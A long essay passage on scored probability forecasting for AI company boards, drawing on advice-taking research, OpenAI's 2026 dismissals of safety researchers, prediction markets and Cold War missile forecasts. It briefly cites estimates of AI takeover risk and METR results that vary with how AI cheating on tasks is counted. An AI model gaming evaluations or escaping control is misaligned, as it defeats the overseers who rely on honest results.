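A forecaster might worry that "17%" sounds weaker than "it won't happen", and there is some evidence for this. In experiments that the psychologists Paul Price and Eric Stone published in 2004, people comparing two financial advisers tended to prefer the one who gave more extreme probabilities, even though that adviser was overconfident.

Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons (2018) distinguished advisers who seem unsure from advice that includes uncertainty. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants rated confident advisers above those who said they were "not sure", but didn't mark advisers down for giving a probability or a range. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often picked the one whose advice was uncertain. A forecaster can therefore probably say "the chance is 17%" without losing credibility, as long as she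 says it confidently.

False certainty can also hurt a forecaster's credibility. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues found in 2007 that an error did more damage to a witness's credibility if the witness had been confident about it. This helps an honest forecaster only if her audience learns that an overconfident rival was wrong. A juror may hear the correction within the hour, but a board may wait a year to find out whether a model crossed a threshold, and by then its members may not remember which forecaster was certain.

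### What the experiments leave out

Almost all the participants in these experiments took advice from strangers. In 111 of the 129 data sets that Bailey and colleagues combined, people received the advice through a computer, and they met the adviser face to face in only two. The researchers also excluded group decisions, and boards decide as groups. We therefore don't know whether directors who have worked with a head of safety for five years would ignore her forecast because she always worries, give it a weight of 0.5, or adopt it outright.

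The stakes were usually small too, and the advisers had nothing to lose. An AI company's forecaster may depend on the chief executive for her budget, promotion or job, so she may lower her estimate from 17% to 12% before the meeting. The measure can't detect this because it starts with the advice the listener receives. If the chief executive gives her 12% a weight of 1, that looks like complete trust, even though the chief executive never heard her original estimate.

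A distrustful director might move away from the advice, lowering a 5% guess to 3% because a known alarmist said 17%. Researchers usually record that as a weight of zero, the same as ignoring the advice. A company could find out how its directors behave by asking them to write down an estimate before and after they read the forecast.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They responded with an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argued that nobody can develop superintelligence safely unless the people closest to the risks can work in "high-trust, high-bandwidth" ways with each other and with outside experts. They said the dismissals had made their former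 colleagues afraid to speak.

OpenAI gave a different account. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, and said it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). In its statement, OpenAI did not specify which policies each researcher had broken.

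The researchers' letter covers each case. Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, when OpenAI was still working out its policies. He said OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. He said he had discussed this with board members and senior executives and had removed sensitive details before sharing documents. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting and had asked for that access to end. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

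Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the researchers are describing their own conduct and OpenAI has not published its investigation. OpenAI called its policies clear, while the researchers said the company had been developing them in real time. Balesni relied on an "understanding" that senior people supported his work. Such an understanding lets someone act quickly but offers little protection if the senior people later remember it differently.

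The three researchers wanted trust, but they also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They urged it to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, a promise it partly kept in November. Their letter is about raising safety concerns in general, not forecasts, but a forecaster with an early hunch about the next model needs the same freedom to mention it before she can prove it.

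### A forecaster on the board committee

In September 2026, Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. He had helped develop a standard method for training chatbots with human feedback while working at OpenAI, and left in 2021 to found an alignment research organisation. His appointment put someone who has published forecasts among the people who oversee the company's executives.

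Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. These figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He described his two estimates as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

The estimate soon changed. According to Constantin (2026), Christiano said in a podcast published on 16 November that the risk of an AI takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He cited recent mathematical results from AI systems among his reasons. Constantin's headline, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is more definite than Christiano's comparison, which would fit even his September figure of 4%, since 4% is closer in ratio to 10% than to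 1%.

These estimates are as hard to score as those of any rare disaster, and a takeover might leave nobody to score them. Christiano also gave "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year unless the industry slows down. That forecast would be easier to check if people first agreed on what counts as superintelligence.

An expert can still make the committee much more effective. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, directors may have to request reports that executives don't send them, and a director who makes forecasts himself is more likely to know what is missing. He can ask why a trend starts in 2024, or what the team would predict if the newest training method kept working.

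An expert director also brings risks. Like Logg's national security professionals, he may give too little weight to other people's forecasts. The other directors may defer to him, so that the committee ends up with one person's estimate. Staff who know his published numbers may also present their own in a way they think will please or reassure him. None of these risks is specific to Christiano, and I have seen no evidence that any of this has happened at OpenAI.

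In his September statement, Christiano wrote that joining was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". In November he argued that AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better, though he admitted that few people share this view. He stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen, so his comments don't show whether the board agrees with him or whether the company will act.

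### The case for and against informal trust

A chief executive who trusts a researcher can act on a two-minute conversation, while a written forecast may need several reviewers. The researcher can also mention things that rarely get into a report, such as a new training method that has worked suspiciously well in two small runs. Leaders have also relied on informal trust in defence advisers, such as Frederick Lindemann in Britain and John von Neumann in the United States.

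Candour may be the strongest argument for letting people raise warnings informally, since they sometimes say things in private that they would not put in writing. OpenAI's directors, for example, heard about the GPT-4 test in India from an employee in a hallway. They would have missed it if the company had allowed warnings only in official reports.

But executives trust a particular person, and that trust is lost when the person leaves. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI lost its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder John Schulman and a large number of safety researchers in 2024. Johannes Heidecke, who announced his departure as head of safety systems in 2026, had been at the company since 2021, according to The Next Web. A successor can take over his files and job title, but executives won't necessarily trust her as much.

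A job that gives a forecaster influence with executives may make everyone else less likely to believe her. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 partly because he hoped to warn the public more effectively from outside. He said such warnings are "often dismissed as hype when they come from industry" (quoted in Fortune, 2024).

Leaders who rely on informal trust also favour advisers who agree with them, and experience may not correct this. For example, a chief executive might think Heron 3 has a 5% chance of crossing its threshold, while one adviser says 6% and another correctly says 17%. There is still an 83% chance that Heron 3 stays below the threshold. If it does, the first adviser looks wiser and the chief executive listens to him more next time. The chief executive would need many forecasts to see that the second adviser is better, and may stop asking her long before then.

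Finally, trust is hard to audit. If a chief executive decides not to build a safeguard after a conversation in a corridor, directors can't check what the forecaster said, how sure she was, or whether her earlier forecasts were right. The two of them may honestly remember the conversation differently. A note with the date, the forecaster's name, the event and the probability would take a minute to write, and would let directors compare the forecast with what happened.

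## Scored forecasting methods and whether leaders use them

A dated probability forecast becomes much more useful when someone compares it with what happened. If a forecaster does this for every prediction, following written steps that a colleague could repeat, directors can judge her method without knowing her. Much of the work is writing the question to be forecast.

A forecast can be scored only if its question is resolvable, which fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* defines as having clear, observable criteria and a deadline. "Will Heron 3 be dangerously good at hacking?" fails this standard because people could still disagree about the answer after the tests. A resolvable version is "Will Heron 3 break into at least 33 of the 40 practice systems by 31 October, using the standard tools and no more than five attempts on each?" The wording also has to settle awkward cases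 in advance. METR's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR treated cheating, so forecasters who had predicted 12 hours and 300 hours could both have claimed success.

### The Brier score

The usual measure for an event that either happens or doesn't is the Brier score, which Abaluck also proposes for his AI forecasters:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if not. The worst possible score is 1, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

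Suppose two forecasters at the company that makes Heron, Ruth and Daniel, answer five questions in January.

| Question | Ruth | Daniel | Outcome | Ruth's score | Daniel's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron 3 finishes training by 31 October | 80% | 100% | Yes | 0.04 | 0 |
| It breaks into at least 26 practice systems | 90% | 100% | Yes | 0.01 | 0 |
| It breaks into at least 33 | 20% | 0% | No | 0.04 | 0 |
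| A rival's model breaks into more than 12 by June | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Someone publishes a way around Heron 2's filter by March | 30% | 90% | No | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Average | | | | 0.054 | 0.164 |

Daniel was closer on four of the five questions, but his average is three times as bad because he was confidently wrong about the filter. If someone had published a trick in March, the ranking would have reversed, with Daniel averaging 0.004 and Ruth 0.134. Five questions are far too few to choose between them.

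The score does reward honesty. If Ruth believes the probability is q but writes p, the score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term is zero only when she writes the probability she believes. The second depends on how uncertain the event is, and she can't reduce it by writing a different number. It is small for events that are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to, so comparing two people's scores is fair only if they answered the same questions.

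The penalty for a little dishonesty is small, though. If Ruth believes 17% but writes 5% to please an executive, her expected score worsens only from 0.141 to 0.156. A director would need about 150 such questions to distinguish her reliably from an honest colleague.

Forecasts of rare events are harder to score. Suppose Daniel gives a 1% chance to each of ten unrelated disasters, and none happens. If 1% is right, there was a 90% chance that none would happen. If the true chance of each was 10%, there was still a 35% chance. With 29 disasters, that chance would fall below 5%, low enough to make 10% an unlikely explanation, but no AI company has 29 comparable disasters to forecast.

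### The intelligence tournaments

According to Horowitz, two American government research agencies launched about a dozen forecasting programmes between 2008 and 2018. The best known is a tournament that IARPA, the intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. Several teams of researchers recruited volunteers, asked them to estimate the probabilities of events abroad, and competed to find the most accurate way of combining the estimates.

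The winner was the Good Judgment Project, led by psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock. It taught its volunteers about cognitive biases, put them in teams to share their reasoning, tracked their results and then combined their forecasts statistically, according to Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. The formula gave extra weight to the people with the best records, whom the project called superforecasters. Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that the project beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second.

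One study cited by fp21 found that untrained forecasters were 36% more accurate than random guessing, and forecasters with an hour of training were 41% more accurate. fp21 also cites evidence that people with access to classified information forecast no better than people without it, and that regional specialists did no better than others on questions about their region.

IARPA also helped launch a prediction market on the intelligence agencies' classified network in 2010. In a prediction market, people buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount, say $1, if an event happens. A price of 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. The intelligence market used points instead of money.

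Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found this market more accurate than ordinary intelligence reports. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so five analysts had to judge what probability each one implied. Mandel, in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, urged some scepticism about whether the market had outperformed the reports and whether the wisdom of a crowd was the reason. The five analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's. The tournament results are stronger evidence, because all the participants gave numerical probabilities from the start.

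Skill at forecasting foreign affairs may not carry over to AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, describes an experiment from 2021 to 2023 on forecasting AI test scores. Both machine learning researchers and superforecasters underestimated progress. By the second year the researchers had improved their calibration, while the superforecasters still underestimated it. An AI company that wants to copy the forecasting tournaments should probably copy their scoring and use it to find out who forecasts AI well.

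### Markets inside companies

*Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) examines markets at Google, Ford and the materials company Koch Industries. Cowgill had helped start Google's markets as an employee, and Zitzewitz had worked briefly at Google and Ford.

| | Google, 2005–07 | Ford, 2010 | Koch, 2008–13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who could trade | All employees | Staff with relevant expertise | 58 selected employees |
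| Active traders | 1,465 | 902 | 57 |
| Main subjects | Company goals, demand, launch dates | Weekly car sales, popularity of new features | The economy, commodity prices, politics |
| Reward | Raffle with $10,000 in prizes each quarter | Raffle for $100 gift certificates | Recognition only |
| Market's squared error, as a share of the experts' | 73% | 74% | 91–92% |

Squared error works like the Brier score but also covers quantities such as sales. The comparison at Ford is the most demanding, because the company employed professionals to forecast sales and planned production around their figures. It is also the least certain, with only 78 forecasts. If the market and the expert were equally good, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. The statistical evidence from Google and Koch is much stronger, but the "experts" there were people the organisers had asked to help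 set up the questions, and they may not have tried as hard.

Google employees' bets were too optimistic, especially about whether projects would finish on time. People working on a project, and their friends, tended to bet on its success. They made only about a tenth of the trades, and other knowledgeable employees bet against them. The bias had essentially disappeared by the end of the period. An AI company that let only the Heron 3 team forecast Heron 3 would lose the correction that other employees' bets provide.

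Ford's markets on car features were the least accurate of all. In the two weeks that Cowgill and Zitzewitz could study, traders badly overestimated how focus groups would react to features that had only mixed support among employees. Yet Ford announced in 2011 that it had dropped a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner because of trading in its features market. Ford's managers had a decision to make about each feature, and the forecast was about that decision. (Dropping the two may well have been sensible, if even optimistic traders had doubts.)

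### Accurate forecasts that almost nobody cited

The American intelligence prediction market attracted an estimated 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people. One official estimated that analysts cited it in only 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ran out in 2020. To find out why, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz interviewed 25 national security professionals for *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (2022). None knew of any attempt to include forecasts made with the tournament's methods in a finished report.

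Fifteen of the 25 blamed bureaucracy. Analysts had little to gain professionally from citing the crowd's forecasts, and some had something to lose, because scoring creates a record of who was wrong. The market also gave junior and senior analysts' views equal standing. No office took lasting responsibility for it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint estimates, took it over and then returned it to IARPA, whose leaders decided that running a finished system was outside the agency's research role.

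Fourteen said decision-makers weren't interested. One argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is often true of AI as well. The Heron 3 safeguard, for example, is worth building if the probability is above 10%, so the board can ignore the difference between 20% and 40%, but not between 4% and 17%, which fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A forecaster who knows the threshold can tell leaders which differences matter.

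Twelve thought too few people knew how accurate the forecasts were. One former sceptic said he had assumed the market was for "people who were bored". Only two said the system was hard to use, and only two said people distrusted a method when they couldn't see how it worked. Better software or a clearer explanation of the formula therefore probably wouldn't have saved the market.

The interviewees largely agreed that a senior "champion" with authority, and preferably a budget, would have helped get the forecasts read, even though the method was designed to make personal standing irrelevant. If one high-ranking official had asked to see the crowd's forecast in every report, analysts would have had a reason to include it. One interviewee thought that a few stories of forecasts that had changed a decision would help more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

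Fifteen of the 25 would also have required analysts to mention the crowd's forecast and explain any disagreement with it. Opponents feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. The equivalent in an AI company would be a rule that the head of safety's summary must quote the forecasters' number and explain any departure from it. Under such a rule, Heron's directors would have seen the 17% figure even if the head of safety had treated the requirement as a formality.

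These interviews record opinions about causes, and the sample is small. The researchers mostly approached people who already had some connection with forecasting projects. They drew the figures mainly from answers to a question about how to make new forecasting projects permanent, which was likely to prompt answers about funding and managers. Horowitz had been an investigator on the Good Judgment Project. Still, people who liked the market had a motive to blame its critics' ignorance, yet more of them blamed the lack of incentives and interest than blamed ignorance.

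### Britain's Cosmic Bazaar

The British government launched a forecasting platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020. Civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast events such as whether China would invade Taiwan by a certain date, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). In the first year, 1,300 people from 41 government departments and elsewhere made more than 10,000 forecasts, The Economist reported.

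Unlike the American market, the platform had an obvious owner, the office that leads on standards for British intelligence analysis. By February 2023 it had about 2,000 forecasters and an agreement to compare answers on science and technology questions with INFER, an American programme (INFER, 2023). Perry World House (2022), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, had already called the platform a success and a model for the United States, where the National Intelligence Council was about to try crowd forecasting again.

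Cosmic Bazaar has since ended, although its forecasting work may restart, according to Ingber's *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies, militaries*. Having a committed owner evidently didn't guarantee that it would last. The published figures measure participation, so they show that officials enjoyed forecasting, or at least kept doing it, but not whether it ever changed a minister's decision.

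### What happened when the founders left Google

Google's first market, called Prophit, covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly goals, and its prices appeared on the internal home page. Its founders wanted to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law was an obstacle. They left or moved on one by one, and the last markets paid out in mid-2011. According to Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*, Cowgill later wrote to the group that they should have treated the internal version as a product in its own right.

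Schwarz started a second market at Google, Gleangen, in April 2020. About 15,000 employees had placed a bet by late 2022. He left in October 2022, and the market was still running in August 2024. It probably outlived his departure partly because it had become a staffed part of the company's behavioural economics team. Prophit, by contrast, had struggled to get engineers for its public launch and had lost most of its core team. This comparison covers only two cases, and Prophit's failed public launch would have hurt it anyway.

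Gleangen had many users but wasn't influential. Schwarz offered it to the managers who forecast how many computers Google's data centres would need. An error in those forecasts could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would improve accuracy, but their priorities were forecasts they could adjust, explain and feed into other systems. They also used the existing process partly to settle which parts of the business got scarce resources. At the self-driving car company Waymo, where Schwarz had built an earlier prototype, a vice president told him that the forecasts would help spread safety figures across divisions, and that the vice president's own division was trying to restrict those figures.

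In 2022, Gleangen ran a contest on large language models, which is the case closest to this subject. Employees forecast how large Google's next model would be and when Google would add such models to Gmail. Six months in, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which surprised Google's executives much more than it surprised the staff who worked on language models. Schwarz concluded that the contest's questions were the wrong ones, because executives would have wanted to know about OpenAI's next model and Microsoft's products. Employees had knowledge that the contest could have collected, but executives wouldn't have learned it from forecasts on the Gmail question, even ones with a perfect Brier score.

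Some leaders don't want to see unfavourable forecasts. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior management had a prediction market closed or limited after its prices pointed to trouble with a project. One of the projects became a well-known debacle. The managers may have had defensible reasons, since a price that suggests a product is failing can demoralise staff and count as inside information. Google avoided markets on the goals that mattered most to its share price. A publicly traded AI company would face the same difficulty with a market on its next model's abilities, and might have to limit it to a small group, as Koch did.

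### Asking what a decision would change

Sarma and colleagues offer another explanation for why leaders neglect forecasts. A 20% chance of some event tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular action would raise or lower it. They recommend conditional questions, which ask for the probability under each course of action. (Language models wrote most of the RAND report's text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

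Take the question "Will the model cross the threshold by June?" A conditional version has two parts:

- If the company starts its largest reinforcement learning run in February, as planned, will the model cross the threshold by 30 June?
- If the company postpones that run until May, will the model cross the threshold by 30 June?

Suppose the security system will be ready in July. If the model crosses the threshold before then, the company must halt work, which would cost $100 million. Postponing the run would cost $30 million. The forecasters think there is an 80% chance that the company will stick to its plan, so a single forecast has to average the cases where it does and where it doesn't.

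| | Run in February | Run in May | Single forecast | Expected saving from postponing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case A | 60% | 15% | 51% | $45 million |
| Case B | 52% | 48% | 51% | $4 million |

The board should postpone in case A and go ahead in case B, but the single forecast is 51% in both. That forecast also includes a guess about what the board will do, and the board doesn't need a forecaster to predict its own decision.

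Answers to conditional questions can mislead a board when the condition is a decision that depends on how capable the model appears. Suppose forecasters know that the company would postpone the run only if early tests looked alarming. A postponement would then be evidence that the model is unusually strong, so an honest forecaster might give a higher probability of crossing the threshold if the company postpones than if it doesn't. A board that read the difference as the effect of postponing would conclude that delay makes the model more dangerous. The question therefore has to specify when and why the company chooses, for example "if the board decides on 1 February, before any test results, to postpone". For minor choices, such as which of two filters to try first, the company could avoid the problem by tossing a coin.

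Scoring is also harder, because only one of the two courses happens. If the run starts in February, the forecast for May is void, and nobody can check the 45-point difference that justified the decision. A company can still score the forecast for the course it chose, and over many decisions it will learn whether those forecasts are accurate.

Several intelligence officials complained in the interviews that forecasts were interesting but gave them nothing to act on, which fits RAND's diagnosis, as does Ford's use of its features market. Neither case tested whether leaders use conditional forecasts more than unconditional ones. A company could easily test this by giving its safety committee both kinds for a year. Sarma and colleagues themselves expect that linking forecasts to plans will require direction from senior people, so a champion would still be needed.

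### Risks that nobody can score

Critics would be largely right to object that scoring works for forecasts of car sales and test results, but the reason to forecast AI at all is the danger of a catastrophe that has never happened. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) because it hasn't arrived. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from non-experts'.

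Their remedy, like Abaluck's, is to score forecasters on more frequent events, in this case through tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away. This can't validate a forecast of catastrophe, but it can validate parts of one. Suppose Heron's risk analysts break the danger of theft into three steps:

17% × 10% × 20% = 0.34%

The first figure is the chance that Heron 3 crosses the threshold. The second is the chance that someone then steals it, and the third is the chance that the thieves use it for a billion-dollar attack. The company can score forecasts like the first every few months. It can learn something about the second by hiring a team to try to steal the model and asking forecasters beforehand whether the team will succeed. It has only arguments to support the third. If that figure could be anything from 2% to 100%, the combined chance could range from 0.034% to 1.7%.

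A director who sees the three steps knows which number is backed by a track record and which is a guess, and can spend money on the steps the company understands. I think this is a good reason to score what can be scored, as long as nobody presents the final 0.34% as if the track record covered the whole estimate.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

At a company-wide meeting, a senior Google executive admitted that the company had failed for six quarters in a row to fill an important post. Employees had bet heavily against the hire in Google's internal prediction market. The executive said the company had since changed its plans for the post, and it made the hire that quarter. Anyone who had forecast another failure would have scored badly, even though the warning had helped the company make the hire.

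A forecast can also make itself more likely to come true. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about how fast computer chips were improving and became a schedule that the industry worked to. If an AI company's forecasters announce that a model will reach some ability by March, the engineers may treat March as a deadline. The forecast then scores well partly because people read it, and the company may have sped up a danger it only meant to predict.

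Conditional questions help here because a condition such as "if the company makes no further changes to the plan" distinguishes a warning that leaders acted on from a mistaken forecast. Someone has to record any change when it happens, or forecasters will be tempted to excuse every miss by saying that the plan had changed. Forecasters can also seal their answers to some questions until the result is known. This stops the forecast from affecting the result it is scored against, but it also means leaders can't use the forecast for that decision, so sealing suits practice questions better than urgent ones.

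### What AI companies publish

No AI company appears to publish a scored record of its internal capability forecasts. OpenAI's predictions of GPT-4's loss and coding performance come closest, but OpenAI reported them after it knew the results, and readers can't tell how many other predictions it made. Anthropic will grade its progress on its published safety goals, but those grades will reflect effort as well as foresight.

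Anthropic has an internal prediction market. An employee, Keri Warr, announced it at a forecasting conference in 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers", according to Schwarz. That focus suggests its organisers had learned from Google's experience. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the market's questions or scores, or an example of a decision the market changed.

A company can reasonably keep a forecast about next year's model secret, but secrecy is a weak excuse for withholding the average score of last year's forecasts. Each January, the company could give an outside assessor such as METR a sealed list of its questions and probabilities. A year later, the assessor could publish the number of questions and the average score. The sealed list would prevent the company from choosing its best predictions afterwards, and the company's directors would get the same figures.

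## Defence forecasts that trusted advisers carried to the top

Most AI capability forecasts are too recent or too secret for anyone to judge. But scientists have forecast weapons for generals and ministers since the 1940s, and historians have had time to compare those forecasts with what happened. Four well-documented cases show how a leader's trust in an adviser can give weight to a forecast, whether the forecast is good or bad.

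### Von Kármán's missile with wings

In September 1944 General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, asked Theodore von Kármán to forecast air power decades ahead. Von Kármán, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, was perhaps the world's leading theorist of flight and had been Arnold's friend for about ten years. Von Kármán didn't want to take orders in a military hierarchy, so Arnold promised to be his only boss and set no deadline, according to Gorn's *Prophecy Fulfilled* (1994), an official Air Force volume.

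Von Kármán recruited about three dozen experts. In spring 1945 several of them followed the Allied armies into Germany and interviewed the engineers who had developed the V-2, a ballistic missile (a rocket that coasts to its target after its engine stops). This let them extrapolate from machines that already worked.

In *Where We Stand*, completed in August 1945, von Kármán predicted that aircraft would fly far faster than sound and that unmanned weapons would reach targets several thousand miles away. He also noticed that more destructive bombs need less accurate aim, writing that the atomic bomb's wide zone of damage "diminishes the required precision". Eight years later, the same reasoning persuaded the Air Force to build its first intercontinental missile.

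But von Kármán expected two types of long-range missile, both with wings. One would be a successor to the V-2, and the other a pilotless jet flying at about twice the speed of sound. The missiles that replaced many bombers had neither wings nor jet engines. Gainor (2011), in *The United States Air Force and the Emergence of the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile*, describes the two American winged missiles meant to cross oceans. Navaho never entered service, and Snark was in service only from 1959 to 1961.

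When research money shrank after the war, the Air Force kept funding winged missiles and cancelled MX-774, its wingless long-range rocket. Von Kármán's report may not have been the reason, since many Air Force engineers already thought jets were more promising for long flights. Arnold had asked for a bold forecast from outside the service, but its view of winged missiles matched what the service already believed.

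The full study, *Toward New Horizons*, filled thirteen volumes and reached Arnold on 15 December 1945. He had suffered a serious heart attack in October and wanted the report while he still had the standing to promote it. He retired early the next year. The Air Force followed the recommendations to set up permanent bodies, including a scientific advisory board and an engineering test centre.

Von Kármán's advice on money fared worse. He proposed giving peacetime research 5% of the annual wartime budget, which would be a quarter of the total if the budget fell by 80%. The Air Force cut its research funds instead. A new commander could reverse a spending plan that depended on Arnold more easily than he could abolish an advisory board.

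Von Kármán listed eight main predictions in *Where We Stand* without giving a date or probability for any of them, so nobody can score them properly. Several were clearly right, but his prediction that only extremely fast aircraft or missiles would get through future defences looks mistaken. Later bombers survived by flying low, jamming radar or avoiding detection, and the subsonic B-52 is still in service.

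### Von Neumann's lighter warhead

In 1951 the Air Force paid the aircraft maker Convair to study another long-range rocket, which became Atlas. According to Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force historian, the rocket had to carry an 8,000-pound atomic warhead 5,000 nautical miles, and half of all shots had to land within 1,500 feet of the target, an error of about 1 part in 20,000. The V-2 could land within about ten miles of its target at a range of 200 miles, an error of 1 part in 20.

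Bernard Schriever, the general who later ran the Atlas programme, told Congress that a missile based on 1951 technology would have weighed a million pounds and needed seven engines. Some Air Force leaders resisted spending more on Atlas because they thought it was still ten years away.

In November 1952 the United States tested its first thermonuclear device. Such weapons get much of their energy from fusing hydrogen and can be hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The device weighed 82 tons, partly because of the equipment that kept its liquid fuel extremely cold. The mathematician John von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller, who worked on thermonuclear weapons, knew that designs with solid fuel would be much lighter. In March 1953 they told the Air Force's Scientific Advisory Board that by 1960 a bomb weighing less than a ton could explode with the force of a megaton,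 or a million tons of TNT.

The forecast included no probability, but it specified a weight, a yield and a date, so anyone with access to the test results could check it later. Until then, very few people could judge it, because the evidence was secret and highly technical.

**Why a bigger explosion allowed a worse aim.** The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows roughly with the cube root of its energy:

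R ∝ Y^(1/3)

R is the distance and Y is the yield. A megaton was about 50 times the yield of the atomic warhead planned for Atlas, and the cube root of 50 is about 3.7. The new warhead could therefore miss by 3.7 times as much and be just as likely to destroy its target. That would relax the accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to about 5,500 feet, or 0.9 nautical miles.

A lighter warhead also helped. Each pound of warhead takes many pounds of fuel, engine and structure to lift, and a small warhead is easier to protect from the heat of re-entry.

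| | 1951 design | Design after the 1954 review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warhead weight | 8,000 pounds | 1,500 pounds |
| Acceptable miss | 1,500 feet | 2 to 3 nautical miles |
| Acceptable miss as a share of range | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 1,700 |
| Missile weight | About 1,000,000 pounds | About 250,000 pounds |
| Engines | 7 | 3 |

In February 1954, a committee under von Neumann recommended a new warhead weight and accuracy for the Atlas missile. It relaxed the accuracy requirement from 1,500 feet to two nautical miles, well beyond what the cube-root rule allowed. Under that rule, a miss distance that large would require about 530 times the yield to do the same damage. The committee presumably accepted less damage to each target or decided that the old standard was stricter than necessary. Bruno Augenstein, a physicist at RAND, which advised the Air Force, had just called the existing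 requirements "very severe". Atlas became practical partly through physics and partly because people reconsidered what they needed from it.

### How Trevor Gardner got the forecast heard

In March 1953 Schriever, still a colonel, came to the board's meeting to talk about a bomber, but he saw at once what a light warhead would do for missiles. In May he went to Princeton to ask von Neumann whether he had understood correctly. He then told Trevor Gardner, a 37-year-old engineer who advised the Secretary of the Air Force on research, and Gardner went to Princeton himself twelve days after Schriever's visit.

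Gardner had already called publicly for a more aggressive missile programme, so he needed little persuading. He was an effective but unpopular advocate. Neufeld includes a description of him as "sharp, abrupt, irascible, cold, unpleasant".

Gardner and Schriever sought confirmation from the Scientific Advisory Board's panel on nuclear weapons, which endorsed the forecast in October. Von Neumann chaired both that panel and the eleven-member committee that Gardner then formed to review the Air Force's long-range missiles. The talk, the panel's report and the committee's report all relied heavily on von Neumann, though an official who saw them might have counted three separate sources. Augenstein's RAND study reached similar conclusions and was more independent, although he had briefed the committee in December.

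The Air Staff, the Air Force's senior military officers, had wanted its own advisory board to run the review. Gardner overcame its resistance, and later recalled that he had chosen members partly for their ability to influence sceptical officers. Two of the members, Simon Ramo and Dean Wooldridge, owned the company he hired to support the committee. After the committee recommended a new organisation to manage Atlas, the Air Force put their company in charge of the programme's technical direction, while barring it from most hardware work. A committee with these members was unlikely to recommend delaying the missile.

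The other members restrained von Neumann where the evidence was thin. He feared that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and an early draft of the report contained strong language about this. His colleagues insisted on a milder statement that a Soviet lead "certainly cannot be ruled out", and he added a personal note of "grave concern". The Soviet programme gained priority only in 1954, at about the same time as the American one. Von Neumann knew a great deal about bombs but had no special knowledge of Soviet rockets, and someone who trusted him in general could easily have overlooked this.

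In March 1954 the Air Force's top commanders endorsed Gardner's plan to spend $1.5 billion on Atlas over five years. They did so partly because they worried that the Army might take over the missile if they refused. On 19 March the Secretary of the Air Force ordered the programme to proceed.

The forecast reached President Eisenhower in 1955. That February, a panel led by James Killian, the president of MIT, warned him about a surprise missile attack. It wanted the National Security Council to recognise the missile as a national effort "of highest priority", as quoted by the Air Force Historical Foundation. That summer Gardner and Schriever briefed Eisenhower in person, and he gave the programme top national priority. Even so, Schriever had to cut his budget request for fiscal year 1958 from $1.67 billion to $1.34 billion.

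| Date | Atlas |
| --- | --- |
| June 1957 | First flight fails |
| December 1957 | Third launch succeeds |
| August 1958 | First flight to complete every step needed for full range |
| September 1959 | First missiles go on duty in California |
| 1962 | Air Force completes deployment |

### How good the missile forecast was

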